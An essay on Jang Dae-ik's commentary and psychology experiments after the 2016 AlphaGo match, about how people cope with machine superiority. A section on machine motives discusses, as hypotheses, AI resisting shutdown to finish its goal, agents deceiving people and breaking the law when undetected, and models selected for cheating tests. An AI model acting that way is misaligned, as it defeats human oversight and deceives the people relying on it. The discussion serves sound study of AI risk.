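# Jang Dae-ik's public commentary on AI after the 2016 AlphaGo–Lee Sedol match

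## The 2016 match and the scholar who commented on it

Jang Dae-ik (장대익, also written Dayk Jang) is a South Korean scholar of evolution and philosopher of science. He was teaching at Seoul National University in March 2016 when AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Over the following years, Jang talked to Korean audiences about what a machine like AlphaGo does and does not show about human minds, and about why people fear being surpassed. His laboratory also ran experiments on that fear.

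### Five games in Seoul

Go, which Koreans call baduk, is a game for two players who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Before AlphaGo, the best programs had reached only the level of good amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan, near the bottom of a scale that runs up to 9. Lee was a 9 dan with 18 world titles, and his match against AlphaGo carried a prize of one million dollars.

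In *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported for the Associated Press from a press conference on 22 February that Lee Sedol was sure he would win in March but less sure about a match a year later. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia noted, when AlphaGo was two games up, that other leading professionals had been just as confident of an overwhelming human victory.

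In February a government-funded software policy institute published a report on AlphaGo by Kim, An and Chu (2016), *AlphaGo의 인공지능* ("AlphaGo's artificial intelligence"). They wrote that people had expected humans to stay ahead at Go for the time being, but that Fan Hui's defeat might upset this expectation sooner than anyone thought. They advised Lee that his best chance was to use tactics few people had used, because the program had probably studied the existing game records, perhaps including his own.

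Lee resigned the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March, which lost him the match. He won the fourth on 13 March. He asked to play black in the fifth, on 15 March, because a win with black would mean more to him, and he lost after 280 moves.

Two moves became famous. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game had a probability of one in 10,000, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's history of the project, and it helped to win the game. Lee said he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was just as unlikely, and AlphaGo immediately made a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tweeted that the program "thought it was doing well" but got confused at move 87, ZME Science (2016) reported. He then corrected himself, saying that the mistake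 had come at move 79 and AlphaGo had only realised it later.

"Creative", "thought" and "realised" are words for minds. Whether they fit depends a good deal on what the program was doing.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

No computer can play chess or Go by following every possible line of play to the end, because there are too many. Kim, An and Chu put the number at about 35⁸⁰ for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go. AlphaGo instead looked mainly at promising moves and judged positions without always playing them out.

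The policy network, a neural network, picked out promising moves. A neural network is a large web of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, are adjusted by a training procedure to improve the output, rather than written by hand. The policy network took the state of the board as input and gave a probability for every point on it. DeepMind first trained it on about 29 million positions from games that people had played on an internet Go server, and kept another million aside as a test. On the test positions, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time. At this stage, it was a model of the moves people tend to play, which are not necessarily the moves that win.

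DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour the moves that led to wins. This is reinforcement learning, or trial and error on a huge scale. The resulting network won 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

A second network, the value network, took the board position and produced a single number, an estimate of who would win from there. 포항공대신문, the campus newspaper of the science university POSTECH, explained that this network learned from positions in the self-play games.

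During a game, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search put the pieces together:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program followed a line of likely moves, with the policy network as its guide.
2. At the end of that line it added a new position.
3. It estimated who was winning there, by combining the value network's number with the result of a fast, rough simulation of the rest of the game.
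4. It passed this estimate back up the line, so that every move along the way looked a little better or a little worse.

The program repeated these steps many times and then played the move it had tried most often. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors in the October match against Fan, and used about the same computing power against Lee.

All of this was meant to raise AlphaGo's chance of winning, regardless of the margin. The program would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by twenty, which is why some of its late moves looked slack to the professional commentators.

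This makes the two famous moves less mysterious, though no less impressive. The one in 10,000 figure for move 37 is the estimated chance that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search, looking further ahead, found that it led to good positions. In the fourth game, AlphaGo collapsed because the same machinery failed, and its estimate of its own chances stayed high for several moves after the position had turned. Lee's word "creative" is defensible if it means finding a strong move that people would almost never consider, but neither the word nor the program's design establishes whether there was any experience behind the move.

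AlphaGo was also a clear case of narrow AI, a system that performs well at one kind of task and cannot do others. It took in only board positions and produced only moves and estimates of who was winning. It could not explain its play, read a news report about the match or play chess. It could not place its own stones either, so Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, sat opposite Lee and placed them.

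A Korean commentator in March 2016 could truthfully say that AlphaGo only played Go, but that was no reason to expect its techniques to be limited to Go. The trained program was much narrower than the method. After the match, Google Korea wrote on its blog that DeepMind's goal was a multi-purpose AI that could learn for itself and help with problems such as climate change and the diagnosis of disease, and that it used games to develop and test algorithms. DeepMind later built AlphaZero, which used self-play, neural networks and tree search to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

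### The shock in Korea

Korean television normally shows Go on specialist channels, but that week it was shown widely. petterhol.me's *The man machine battle moves beyond the board* (2016), a blog post written on a Korean campus after the second game, describes students watching all over the university and lunch restaurants showing the match instead of the usual soap operas. People in Seoul stopped in the street to watch the fourth game, and sales of Go boards jumped, according to Google Korea.

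On 16 March, the day after the last game, the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo ran an editorial that appeared in English as Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock*. The editorial said the public was gripped because the program played "just as humans do", judging the state of the game, provoking Lee at some moments and retreating at others. Forecasters had said that AlphaGo would be strong in local fights but blind to the whole board, and they had been completely wrong. *The AlphaGo shock* also said that AI would probably help or replace people in other fields sooner than expected, and that Korea was behind because its industry clung to hardware, especially memory chips, and looked down on software. It called for a long-term national plan, a change in the law to speed up investment in research, and lessons for the young about the coming age of AI.

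The editorial's forecasts have held up well, but its account of the match is less reliable. The word "provoking" describes how the moves looked to Lee, but a program that compares chances of winning can make such moves without intending to provoke anyone. The editorial also says little about what the defeat meant for people's idea of themselves, beyond the size of the shock.

In April, UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, carried a column on this subject. The columnist wrote that Descartes and Pascal had both held that thought makes humans special, and that people had arrogantly assumed only they were capable of intuition and inference. Watching Lee play AlphaGo had shown the columnist that thinking might no longer be unique to humans. The columnist saw the answer in literature, the arts and the humanities, arguing that only humans can still feel, as when they weep at sad sights or grow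 angry at injustice.

Oddly, the columnist granted that AI might acquire consciousness, self-awareness and will, though no Go program had shown any sign of them. The columnist then drew a new line at emotion, without arguing why it would hold when the last one had not. Still, giving up one human speciality and falling back on another is a real behaviour that researchers can study.

### Jang's training and research

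Jang was well placed to comment on the match. According to his CV at Seoul National University, he received a degree in mechanical engineering in 1994 from KAIST, the Korean science and technology institute. He then earned a master's degree (1997) and a doctorate (2005) in the history and philosophy of science at Seoul National University. He was a visiting researcher at the London School of Economics' centre for the philosophy of science in 2001 and at Kyoto University's primate research institute in 2002. From August 2006 he spent a year at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University in the United States. He joined Seoul National University's College of Liberal Studies in 2010, was an associate professor there at the time of the match, and became a full professor in March 2019.

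The CV lists no AI-related post before June 2020, when he became head of a university centre for AI in education. In November 2020 he became chief executive of Transverse, a company founded under the university's scheme for faculty start-ups. This is the newest entry, so the CV is good evidence for his posts up to late 2020 but not for his current one. Jang Dae-ik is a different person from Zhang Byoung-Tak, an AI researcher whose name also appears as Jang Byung-tak, and from the novelist Jang Kang-myoung.

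Jang was used to public argument before the AlphaGo match. He had won a national award for science writing in 2009 and another for science culture in 2010. When creationists campaigned to change how Korean textbooks treat evolution, he persuaded other academics to petition against them and gave interviews to *Nature* and *Science*, as he recounts on the website of Jang's Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology.

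The same account covers a wide range of research, much of it unrelated to AI, such as work on sexual jealousy, parenting and the units on which natural selection acts. His work on morality deals with how altruism evolved and how people reach moral judgments. That could be relevant to how people judge machines, but he does not make the connection there. Three other strands of his research are much more closely related to AI.

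One is the question of what is unique about humans, his example of a problem that no single science can answer. An early version of this interest appears in Jang (2009), *다윈 인문학과 인문학의 진화* ("Darwinian humanities and the evolution of the humanities"), which opens with a list of scientific advances that had unsettled people's picture of themselves. Reproductive technology had made them reconsider their beliefs about human birth, and brain research had left them wondering whether the brain is the self. The list doesn't include thinking machines, but AlphaGo would fit on it.

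Another is his work on memes, which are units of culture, such as ideas or habits, that spread as people copy them from each other. A standard Go opening is a meme because players learn it from each other, and they copy the winning versions more. Jang has defended and developed the theory that culture evolves in this way, and in *Darwin's Garden*, the last book of a trilogy, he extends it into what he calls a general replicator theory. According to the publisher's summary on Librairie Coréenne's page for the book, humans are "survival machines" for their genes, as other animals are, but also for memes. Their exceptional skill at imitation let them hand down knowledge without genes, and civilisation grew out of that. The summary says the theory also covers artificial objects. Critics doubt that culture comes in separate units, or that people copy it faithfully enough for selection to work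 on it, and Jang acknowledges that the theory is disputed.

If copying and selection shape animals, people and artefacts alike, then machines are not automatically separate in kind from human beings. One chapter of the book is about whether any boundary exists between human and nonhuman, and its title refers to "intentional systems". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who directed the Tufts centre, used that term for anything whose behaviour one can usefully predict by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Hassabis treated AlphaGo this way when he tweeted that it thought it was doing well.

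The third strand is sociality, the subject of his book *UltraSocial*, which treats the ability to live in large groups as what sets humans apart. According to Librairie Coréenne's description, his later book *Radius of Empathy* (2022) traces the divisions in Korean society to too much empathy with one's own side rather than too little empathy overall. His interest in group loyalty extends naturally to the AlphaGo match, which newspapers billed as man against machine. Jang ranks his laboratory's experiments on how people felt threatened by the match, and what they did about it, above all its other work.

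## What Jang said about human minds and the fear of being surpassed, 2016 to 2019

Jang describes those experiments in a few sentences of his research statement on the website of Jang's Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology. They are the best evidence here of how he understood the match. A limited search found no columns, interviews or lectures on AI by Jang from 2016 to 2019, though some may well exist. The rest of this section therefore relies on the statement and on a description of *Darwin's Garden* that is mostly in the publisher's words. Neither source gives his view on whether a program that wins at Go understands, feels or wants anything.

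The research statement has no date. In it Jang mentions the 2018 inter-Korean summits and two and a half years of work on the experiments, so he probably wrote that part in late 2018 or later.

### A threat to the human side

Jang writes that the experiments dealt with the "psychological threats and countermeasures we have actually experienced" in the match. He treats the match as a contest between humans and machines and approaches it through social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. On that theory, Lee was losing on behalf of all humans, so even people who had never played Go could feel that they had lost something.

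In the statement, Jang offers an explanation of why the defeat hurt, but he does not say whether the fear was reasonable, whether evolution had built it into people, or what anyone should do about it. He hoped that this and related studies would help him understand "the social nature of group life".

Explaining a fear psychologically does not show that it is mistaken. In March 2016 a professional Go player could feel humiliated on behalf of humanity and also expect, correctly, that the programs would keep getting stronger. AI systems have since matched or passed human experts in many fields besides Go, so the expectation of being surpassed has proved fairly accurate.

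People can also worry about AI without any wounded pride. An office worker in Seoul who watched the third game and wondered whether they would still have a job next year was worried about money, and would have been even if humanity had no reputation to lose. JoongAng Ilbo's editorial on the AlphaGo shock was mostly about such economic threats. Social identity theory explains much less of this worry than of the injury to human standing, and Jang does not separate the two in his short description.

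By the time he wrote the statement, Jang had also begun to study how people might extend their empathy to groups they do not belong to. He connected this work with ending wars and with the summits between the two Koreas. He does not mention robots, so there is little basis for reading the project as advice on getting along with machines.

### Ultrasociality and what Go leaves out

Jang had by then published *UltraSocial*, which came out of what he calls the naturalisation of sociality. He means using evolutionary biology, psychology and brain science to explain how people live together, as scientists would explain any other trait of a species.

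Librairie Coréenne's description of *Darwin's Garden*, which has a chapter on the same subject, gives some of the evidence behind this approach. Robin Dunbar's "social brain" theory uses the size of the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to predict that human groups will have about 150 members. Dunbar argues that conversation evolved to hold groups of that size together. Primatologists also suggest that the visible whites of human eyes let people follow each other's gaze and so cooperate more easily. Other researchers doubt that brain size can support a figure as exact as 150, but the broader claim that human intelligence developed around other people does not depend on that number.

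Jang does not apply any of this to AlphaGo in the research statement, but the ideas there give a reason not to treat Go as the test of a human mind. A Go player faces one opponent, and both can see everything on the board. Neither has to win the other's trust, work out who is lying or keep a group from falling apart. A program could beat every human at Go without having any of the abilities that a theory of ultrasociality treats as special.

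That position was easier to hold in 2016 than it is now. Language models can converse on almost any subject, having learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If conversation and learning from others are the human speciality, machines can now do much of it too.

A defender of the theory could reply that it is about why people are social as well as what they can do. Human ancestors talked to maintain relationships their lives depended on, while a language model can produce the talk without needing the relationships. This is a real difference between people and machines, but it is a difference in needs, and pointing it out would do little to reassure someone who is afraid of being outperformed.

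Another Korean scholar, Kim Ji-yeon (2017), applied a social view of intelligence directly to the match in *AlphaGo Case Study*, treating the match as an extended Turing test. In the ordinary test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kim followed Harry Collins in holding that intelligence is social and that the test is ultimately a way of telling members of a society from outsiders. In Kim's account of the Seoul match, AlphaGo was the machine trying to pass, Lee was the human witness, and the spectators were the judges. Kim considered the spectators' acceptance of the program important and its technical performance irrelevant.

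The comparison is loose because Turing's judge doesn't know which participant is the machine, while everyone in Seoul knew. Kim's approach still explains why the public's reaction deserves study separately from the program's abilities. However, a crowd's acceptance is evidence about the people in it and cannot show that AlphaGo understood the game.

Much of the talk after the match was about intuition, which the UNIST columnist had thought was unique to humans until AlphaGo won. The word has at least two meanings. A professional Go player's intuition is a fast judgment about which moves are good, learned from playing and studying thousands of games, and AlphaGo's policy network did something comparable when it picked out promising moves. *Darwin's Garden* discusses moral intuition. According to the publisher's description, brain-imaging studies have found that emotion and intuition matter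 as much as reason in moral judgments. AlphaGo's victory was strong evidence that a machine could match a Go player's intuition, but it was no evidence about moral intuition.

### Evolution and the motives of machines

A second fear often accompanies the fear of being surpassed: that a machine cleverer than people will want to rule them. A year before the match, the evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015) argued in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce. Computers don't mind being switched off, so Pagel saw no reason for them to become selfish or manipulative as they became more intelligent.

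Jang does not make this argument in the research statement, and the publisher's description of *Darwin's Garden* does not attribute it to him. The dispute still matters for his work because his general replicator theory extends evolution to artificial objects, which raises the question of what kind of object selection would favour.

Pagel was right that intelligence and ambition are different. AlphaGo became better than Lee at Go without acquiring any interest in power. But a machine doesn't have to value its own survival to protect it. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the machine off halfway, so a capable system could resist being switched off as a means to whatever goal it has. Pagel's remark that intelligence like ours was "still little more than a pipe-dream" also looks wrong now.

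In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, challenged the idea that machines stand outside natural selection. Cha (2023), a senior researcher at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, reviewed the paper in *Natural Selection in Artificial Intelligence*. In Cha's account, the argument begins with competition between companies and between armies. Each side adopts whichever AI agents work best, because a rival will if it doesn't.

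Suppose that one company's agent has a rule never to break the law. A competitor's agent may break the law if it can avoid getting caught, and may risk getting caught only if the fines are no larger than the profits. The second agent will probably make more money, so more companies will want agents like it, and they will spread. This can happen without anyone setting out to build a deceptive machine. As the agents understand human psychology better, they also become better at deceiving people.

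Hendrycks expected the problem to grow once AI systems design their own successors. A human generation takes decades, but he thought AI systems might change hundreds or thousands of times an hour if the hardware allowed it. Leading models are replaced far more slowly, since training one is slow and expensive. The argument about competition depends only on people continuing to choose and copy the more effective agent, so it doesn't require such rapid change.

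Hendrycks proposed better incentives, stronger institutions and a kind of artificial conscience. An AI system with this conscience would consult a simulated assembly whose members represent different values. The members would deliberate, negotiate and vote, so that no single set of values takes over. Hendrycks also wanted governments to regulate AI somewhat as they regulate nuclear power and aviation.

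Cha objected that Hendrycks risked oversimplifying competition and natural selection, and had no clear criteria for calling an AI system selfish or altruistic. This is a serious problem for the argument. In biology, an animal behaves selfishly when it improves its own chances of reproducing at the expense of others. An agent that cheats customers to enrich its owner is harmful, but it could as easily be called loyal as selfish. It's also unclear whether the thing reproducing is the trained model, the company's product line or the methods engineers copy from one another.

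Even so, Cha found the danger hard to dismiss. Cha wrote that evolution by natural selection has historically been inevitable wherever the conditions for it exist, and that competitive pressure is easy to see in society today.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who has written on the subject with Simon Friederich, is less worried. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that the crucial thing to know about a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection, a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish creatures. Three biologists and AI scholars later argued against Boudry and Friederich in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, warning of "evolvable AI". Boudry then answered the question in the title of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much".

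AI companies decide which models to keep and build on, much as dog breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Breeders can select for gentleness even though wolves compete fiercely in the wild, and companies have a reason to select for obedience because most customers would prefer it. This makes an inborn will to dominate less likely than Hendrycks's argument suggests. But while a breeder can see when a dog bites, companies select models partly by their test scores, and a test that cannot detect cheating will favour a model that cheats well. Such selection could produce the rule-breaking agent in Hendrycks's example even while people still make all the choices.

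## His experiments on how people react to machine rivals, and his statements since 2020

In January 2016, before the match between Lee and AlphaGo began, Jang and his colleagues asked students at Seoul National University about their friends. From 8 March, they texted the students links to short questionnaires about who would win the next game and how the students felt about the last result. *Social networks and inference about unknown events* (Bae, Cha and colleagues, 2017) reported the predictions of 63 students.

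They compared the students who had expected Lee to win all or most of the games with everyone else. The second group included anyone who expected Lee to win the match narrowly, which helps explain why most of its members still picked him for the first game. That game took about three and a half hours, and by the end most of the students leaned towards AlphaGo.

The study mainly tested whether people's friendships affect how well they forecast. Among the 43 students with complete data, those whose friends mostly did not know each other predicted the first game better than those with a close-knit circle. Bae and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked other people about film awards, the impeachment of President Park and the American presidential election. The team turned to feelings of threat in its next experiments.

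### What people do when their group loses

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s to explain rivalry between groups. In the theory, people whose group compares badly with another can leave their group (social mobility), try to win next time (social competition), or change the comparison instead of the result (social creativity).

A football fan whose team keeps losing can feel better about supporting it even if the team doesn't improve. The fan can start to care about something else, such as how fairly the team plays, or decide that league tables never mattered much.

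People have fewer choices after a defeat by a machine. They cannot stop being human, and competing at Go looked hopeless by 2017, when a later version of AlphaGo beat the world champion. Social creativity is the obvious remaining response. Here it protects human distinctiveness, the sense that humans have qualities that set them apart from other beings, including machines.

### Four studies of falling back on feeling

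Jang wrote in his research statement at Seoul National University that the experiments had appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The paper, *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), is by Cha, Baek and colleagues, with Jang as the last of seven authors.

A preliminary study found that Lee's defeat had put two human qualities in doubt, rationality and refinement. Psychologists often group these two among the traits that people think raise humans above animals. Emotional responsiveness and warmth belong to a different group, the traits that people think separate humans from machines.

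In the first three studies, the researchers led some participants, but not a control group, to think about how humans compare with machines. They then asked both groups about "alternative" qualities, which the defeat had not threatened, such as emotional responsiveness. In Study 1, the participants who had thought about machines were more inclined than the control group to call these qualities uniquely human. In Studies 2 and 3, they were more inclined to say that humans surpassed machines in them.

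In Study 4, Cha and colleagues found that when people felt humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened qualities, they valued the alternative ones more as part of being human. This is the most important of the four results, because the other three have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just been thinking about computers will naturally notice that computers lack emotion, and may rate emotion as especially human without any injured pride. Study 4 ties the change to a feeling of loss, as social identity theory predicts.

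The result is ironic because rationality used to be the standard answer to what separates people from animals. If people give up that answer and emphasize emotional responsiveness instead, they distinguish themselves from Go programs by a trait they share with dogs.

### Does the threat make people think worse?

The same team also tested whether the threat affects how people perform. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2019) recruited 210 Korean undergraduates for *Combating Identity Threat of Machine*, paid them 10,000 won each and told them they would compete with a machine.

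The experiment went as follows:

1. Each student read one of two news articles about humans and machines competing in rational intelligence. One made the machines sound much more threatening than the other did.
2. Each student then saw what looked like a survey of experts. In the affirmation group, the experts praised human "cognitive openness", which includes flexible and creative thinking, and the students wrote about why humans were superior at it. In the control group, the experts were relatively negative about it.
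3. The students rated how far the machine in the article seemed to threaten human rationality, from 1 to 6.
4. They judged whether 30 logical inferences were valid, believing that the researchers would compare their scores with those of an AI under development at their university. There was no time limit, and they could stop whenever they liked.

One of the problems asked whether "only residents of the city can run for mayor" implies that any resident may run. (It does not.)

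Readers of the threatening article felt more threatened, giving an average threat rating of 4.59, against 3.03 for readers of the milder one. In the control group, students who felt more threatened scored lower, by about half a correct answer for each extra point of threat, when the average score was about 24 out of 30. In the affirmation group, feeling threatened made no difference to the score. Cha and colleagues concluded that machine superiority can reduce people's motivation at intellectual tasks, and that reminding them of another human strength protects them.

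This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers randomly assigned which article each student read, but not how threatened each student felt. Weak reasoners may find clever machines more threatening. That would not explain why the link disappeared in the affirmation group, but the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The correlation between the article a student read and the student's score was almost zero (−0.02). That figure may be unreliable too, because the same table lists an average threat rating of 4.99 for all the students, which is impossible if the two groups averaged 4.59 and 3.03.

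The control group is a bigger problem, because its members read something negative instead of neutral. They read that experts had a rather low opinion of human openness, straight after an article about machines and human reason. The experiment therefore can't show whether praise protected one group or a second piece of bad news discouraged the other.

In the paper, Jang and his co-authors noted that humans usually compare themselves with animals and come out on top. They described Lee's defeat as one of the rare occasions when humans as a group were inferior, and they expected such occasions to become more common. They also suggested, several years before chatbots could write fluent prose, that the retreat from rationality might lead people to value the errors of the human mind.

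### What later studies found

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) described a similar reaction, called the "AI Effect". People who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality or beliefs, as more essential to being human than people who read about trees did. This result supports the main finding of the Seoul experiments with much larger samples, but it has the same weakness, since an article about trees doesn't bring machines to mind.

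*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reported three Chinese experiments, with 920 participants in total, that avoided this weakness. In the main comparison, everyone read about machines. Some read that systems such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Others read that machine agency was still low, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. They all then rated whether abilities such as planning and communication were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7).

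In the first experiment, participants who had read about highly capable machines rated agency at 4.65, while those who had read about limited ones rated it at 5.20. In the second, participants who read about capable machines also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling partly explained the effect. The third experiment manipulated the feeling itself, and agency ratings dropped slightly.

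Ratings of experience, the capacity to feel, did not change in either experiment that measured them. The Chinese participants placed less value on thinking and the same value on feeling, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The Seoul participants had placed more value on feeling, and according to *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, earlier studies had found no change in how important people thought the threatened qualities were.

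The paper's explanation is that any mention of robots, even a Roomba, makes people treat feeling as the human speciality, so comparing two kinds of robot cannot strengthen that view further. This is plausible, and it suggests that the Seoul result depended on a control group that was not thinking about machines. However, the answers about agency could reflect learning rather than self-defence, since a person who finds out that ChatGPT can plan and communicate has good reason to say that these abilities are less specific to humans.

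People probably choose feeling because it is the quality they are least willing to attribute to machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI systems and other entities. They thought AI systems had some agency, more than inanimate objects but less than ants, but they rated ChatGPT as about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

People may find it harder to distinguish themselves from machines by their feelings once machines appear to have feelings too. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI agents show social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a somewhat humanlike mind, and their view of actual people then falls towards their lower view of the machine. This led participants to treat human employees worse. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that no human has, and participants saw a contrast between people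 and the machine instead. AlphaGo showed no emotion, so reactions to it may poorly predict how people will react to a sympathetic chatbot.

People can also value a human quality for practical reasons. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* describes research in which people who were thinking about automation prioritized creativity. They may have done so partly because they see creativity as distinctly human and partly because they hope it will give them an advantage at work. A rating scale would not easily distinguish between these reasons.

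### The retreat in Korean public life

In the UNIST column of April 2016, the writer no longer claimed thinking as the human speciality and chose emotion instead. This looks like a clear example of social creativity, and it closely matches how the Seoul participants reacted.

Not every Korean commentator has seen the same limits to AI. Another columnist later argued that AI could achieve creativity and empathy too. In July 2026 Lee Sedol named conviction, philosophy and narrative as things only humans have. He could hardly have included creativity, since he had called AlphaGo creative during the match.

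These statements are cases of social creativity only if the defeat caused people to change their views. A scholar who had always believed that emotion was the essence of humanity would have written much the same column if Lee had won. The columnist's change of mind about thinking came from watching the match, which fits the theory. Lee's case is harder to judge. He lost to the machine himself, so he had more reason than anyone to look for another measure of human worth. But he had also spent most of his life playing Go, and may know better than most people what a game between two humans has that a game against a program lacks.

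As with the fear of being surpassed, a psychological motive doesn't make the claim false, and the evidence still has to be examined. Language models already write stories and can defend a position under pressure, so Lee's claim fails if that is all he means by narrative and conviction. It is much stronger if narrative means the story of a life that someone has lived, with things to lose. The columnist's claim about emotion likewise depends on whether it means showing sadness, which a chatbot can imitate in words, or feeling it. There is no accepted test for whether a chatbot feels sadness, and neither the columnist's pride nor the public's comparison of ChatGPT with a rock can settle the question.

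The theory does give a reason to be suspicious when someone names a new human speciality each time a machine masters the last one. That person should say in advance what would count against the latest choice.

### From rivals to decision-makers

In 2020 Jang became head of the university's centre for AI in education and chief executive of his own company, Transverse. His CV does not describe what the company sells. If it sells AI products, he has a financial interest in how the public feels about AI, which is relevant when he tells people not to fear it or urges them to use it.

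By 2022 Jang was at Gachon University's college for start-ups and listed entrepreneurship first among his research fields. That year he and Choi Yun-bin, a cognitive science researcher at Seoul National University, published *AI의 의사결정에 대한 도덕판단에서 의인화가 미치는 영향* ("The effect of anthropomorphism on moral judgments of AI decisions"), which reports three experiments on whom people blame when an AI system does wrong. Choi and Jang (2022) began by saying that until recently AI had only beaten people at Go and chess, booked appointments or recommended films, but that it was now helping to decide who gets a job, how doctors diagnose cancer and whether prisoners get parole.

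Participants read about an AI system that interviewed job applicants or worked in medicine or law. Half saw a face and a human name, such as "team leader Jinsu", and half saw an abstract image and a name such as KJI-7. They rated how human the system seemed and how well it could act and feel. They then read a news story in which the system had done something seriously wrong, such as racial discrimination or leaking personal data, and rated how responsible the AI, its developers and the company were.

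The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Setting | Participants | Seemed human, with face and name | Seemed human, without them | Can plan and act | Can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 205 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.58 | 2.46 |
| Medicine | 216 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 4.44 | 2.47 |
| Law | 210 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 4.29 | 2.36 |

Choi and Jang acknowledged that the experimental part of the study failed because the faces and names did not change how human the systems seemed. They relied instead on the participants' own ratings. In all three settings, people who thought the system more human-like also thought it more capable of feeling, and those who thought it more capable of feeling held it more responsible for the harm. How participants rated its ability to plan and act was not consistently linked to blame, and in the job-interview experiment higher ratings were linked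 to less blame.

That is surprising, because courts usually look for planning and intention in a wrongdoer. But these are correlations, and part of the pattern comes from overlap between the questions. The scale for how human a system seemed included an item on whether it appeared conscious, which is close to asking whether it can feel. Respondents who tend to rate everything highly would also produce much the same result.

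Choi and Jang said that their results supported an "organic" view of moral status, in which only a being that can feel can be morally responsible. They suggested that a machine cannot become humanlike without crossing this "experience gap". Their argument is flawed because a survey can show that people link blame with feeling, but not that they are right to do so.

Jang and Choi also cited the earlier experiments on human distinctiveness, which found that people who face a machine's superior reasoning place more value on human sociability and emotion. This finding is awkward to cite next to the claim about the experience gap, because in 2020 Jang and his co-authors had described valuing emotion as a way of coping with defeat. Two years later, he and Choi drew the line between humans and machines at the capacity to feel, where the defeated participants had wanted it. They may be right, but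 they did not consider whether the same motive could have influenced their own conclusion.

Jang remained interested in what people see in machines, and feeling was still central to that interest. He had earlier studied AI as a rival that could make humans feel small, but the 2022 paper is about AI whose decisions can harm them. Choi and Jang also repeated the criticism that government guidelines on AI ethics are too abstract, and not binding enough, to have much effect on companies. That concern is more practical than anything in Jang's short account of the AlphaGo experiments.

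They ran these experiments before the release of ChatGPT made conversation with a machine ordinary. A brief search found no statement by Jang about ChatGPT or the tenth anniversary of the match in March 2026, but the search was too limited to suggest that he made none.
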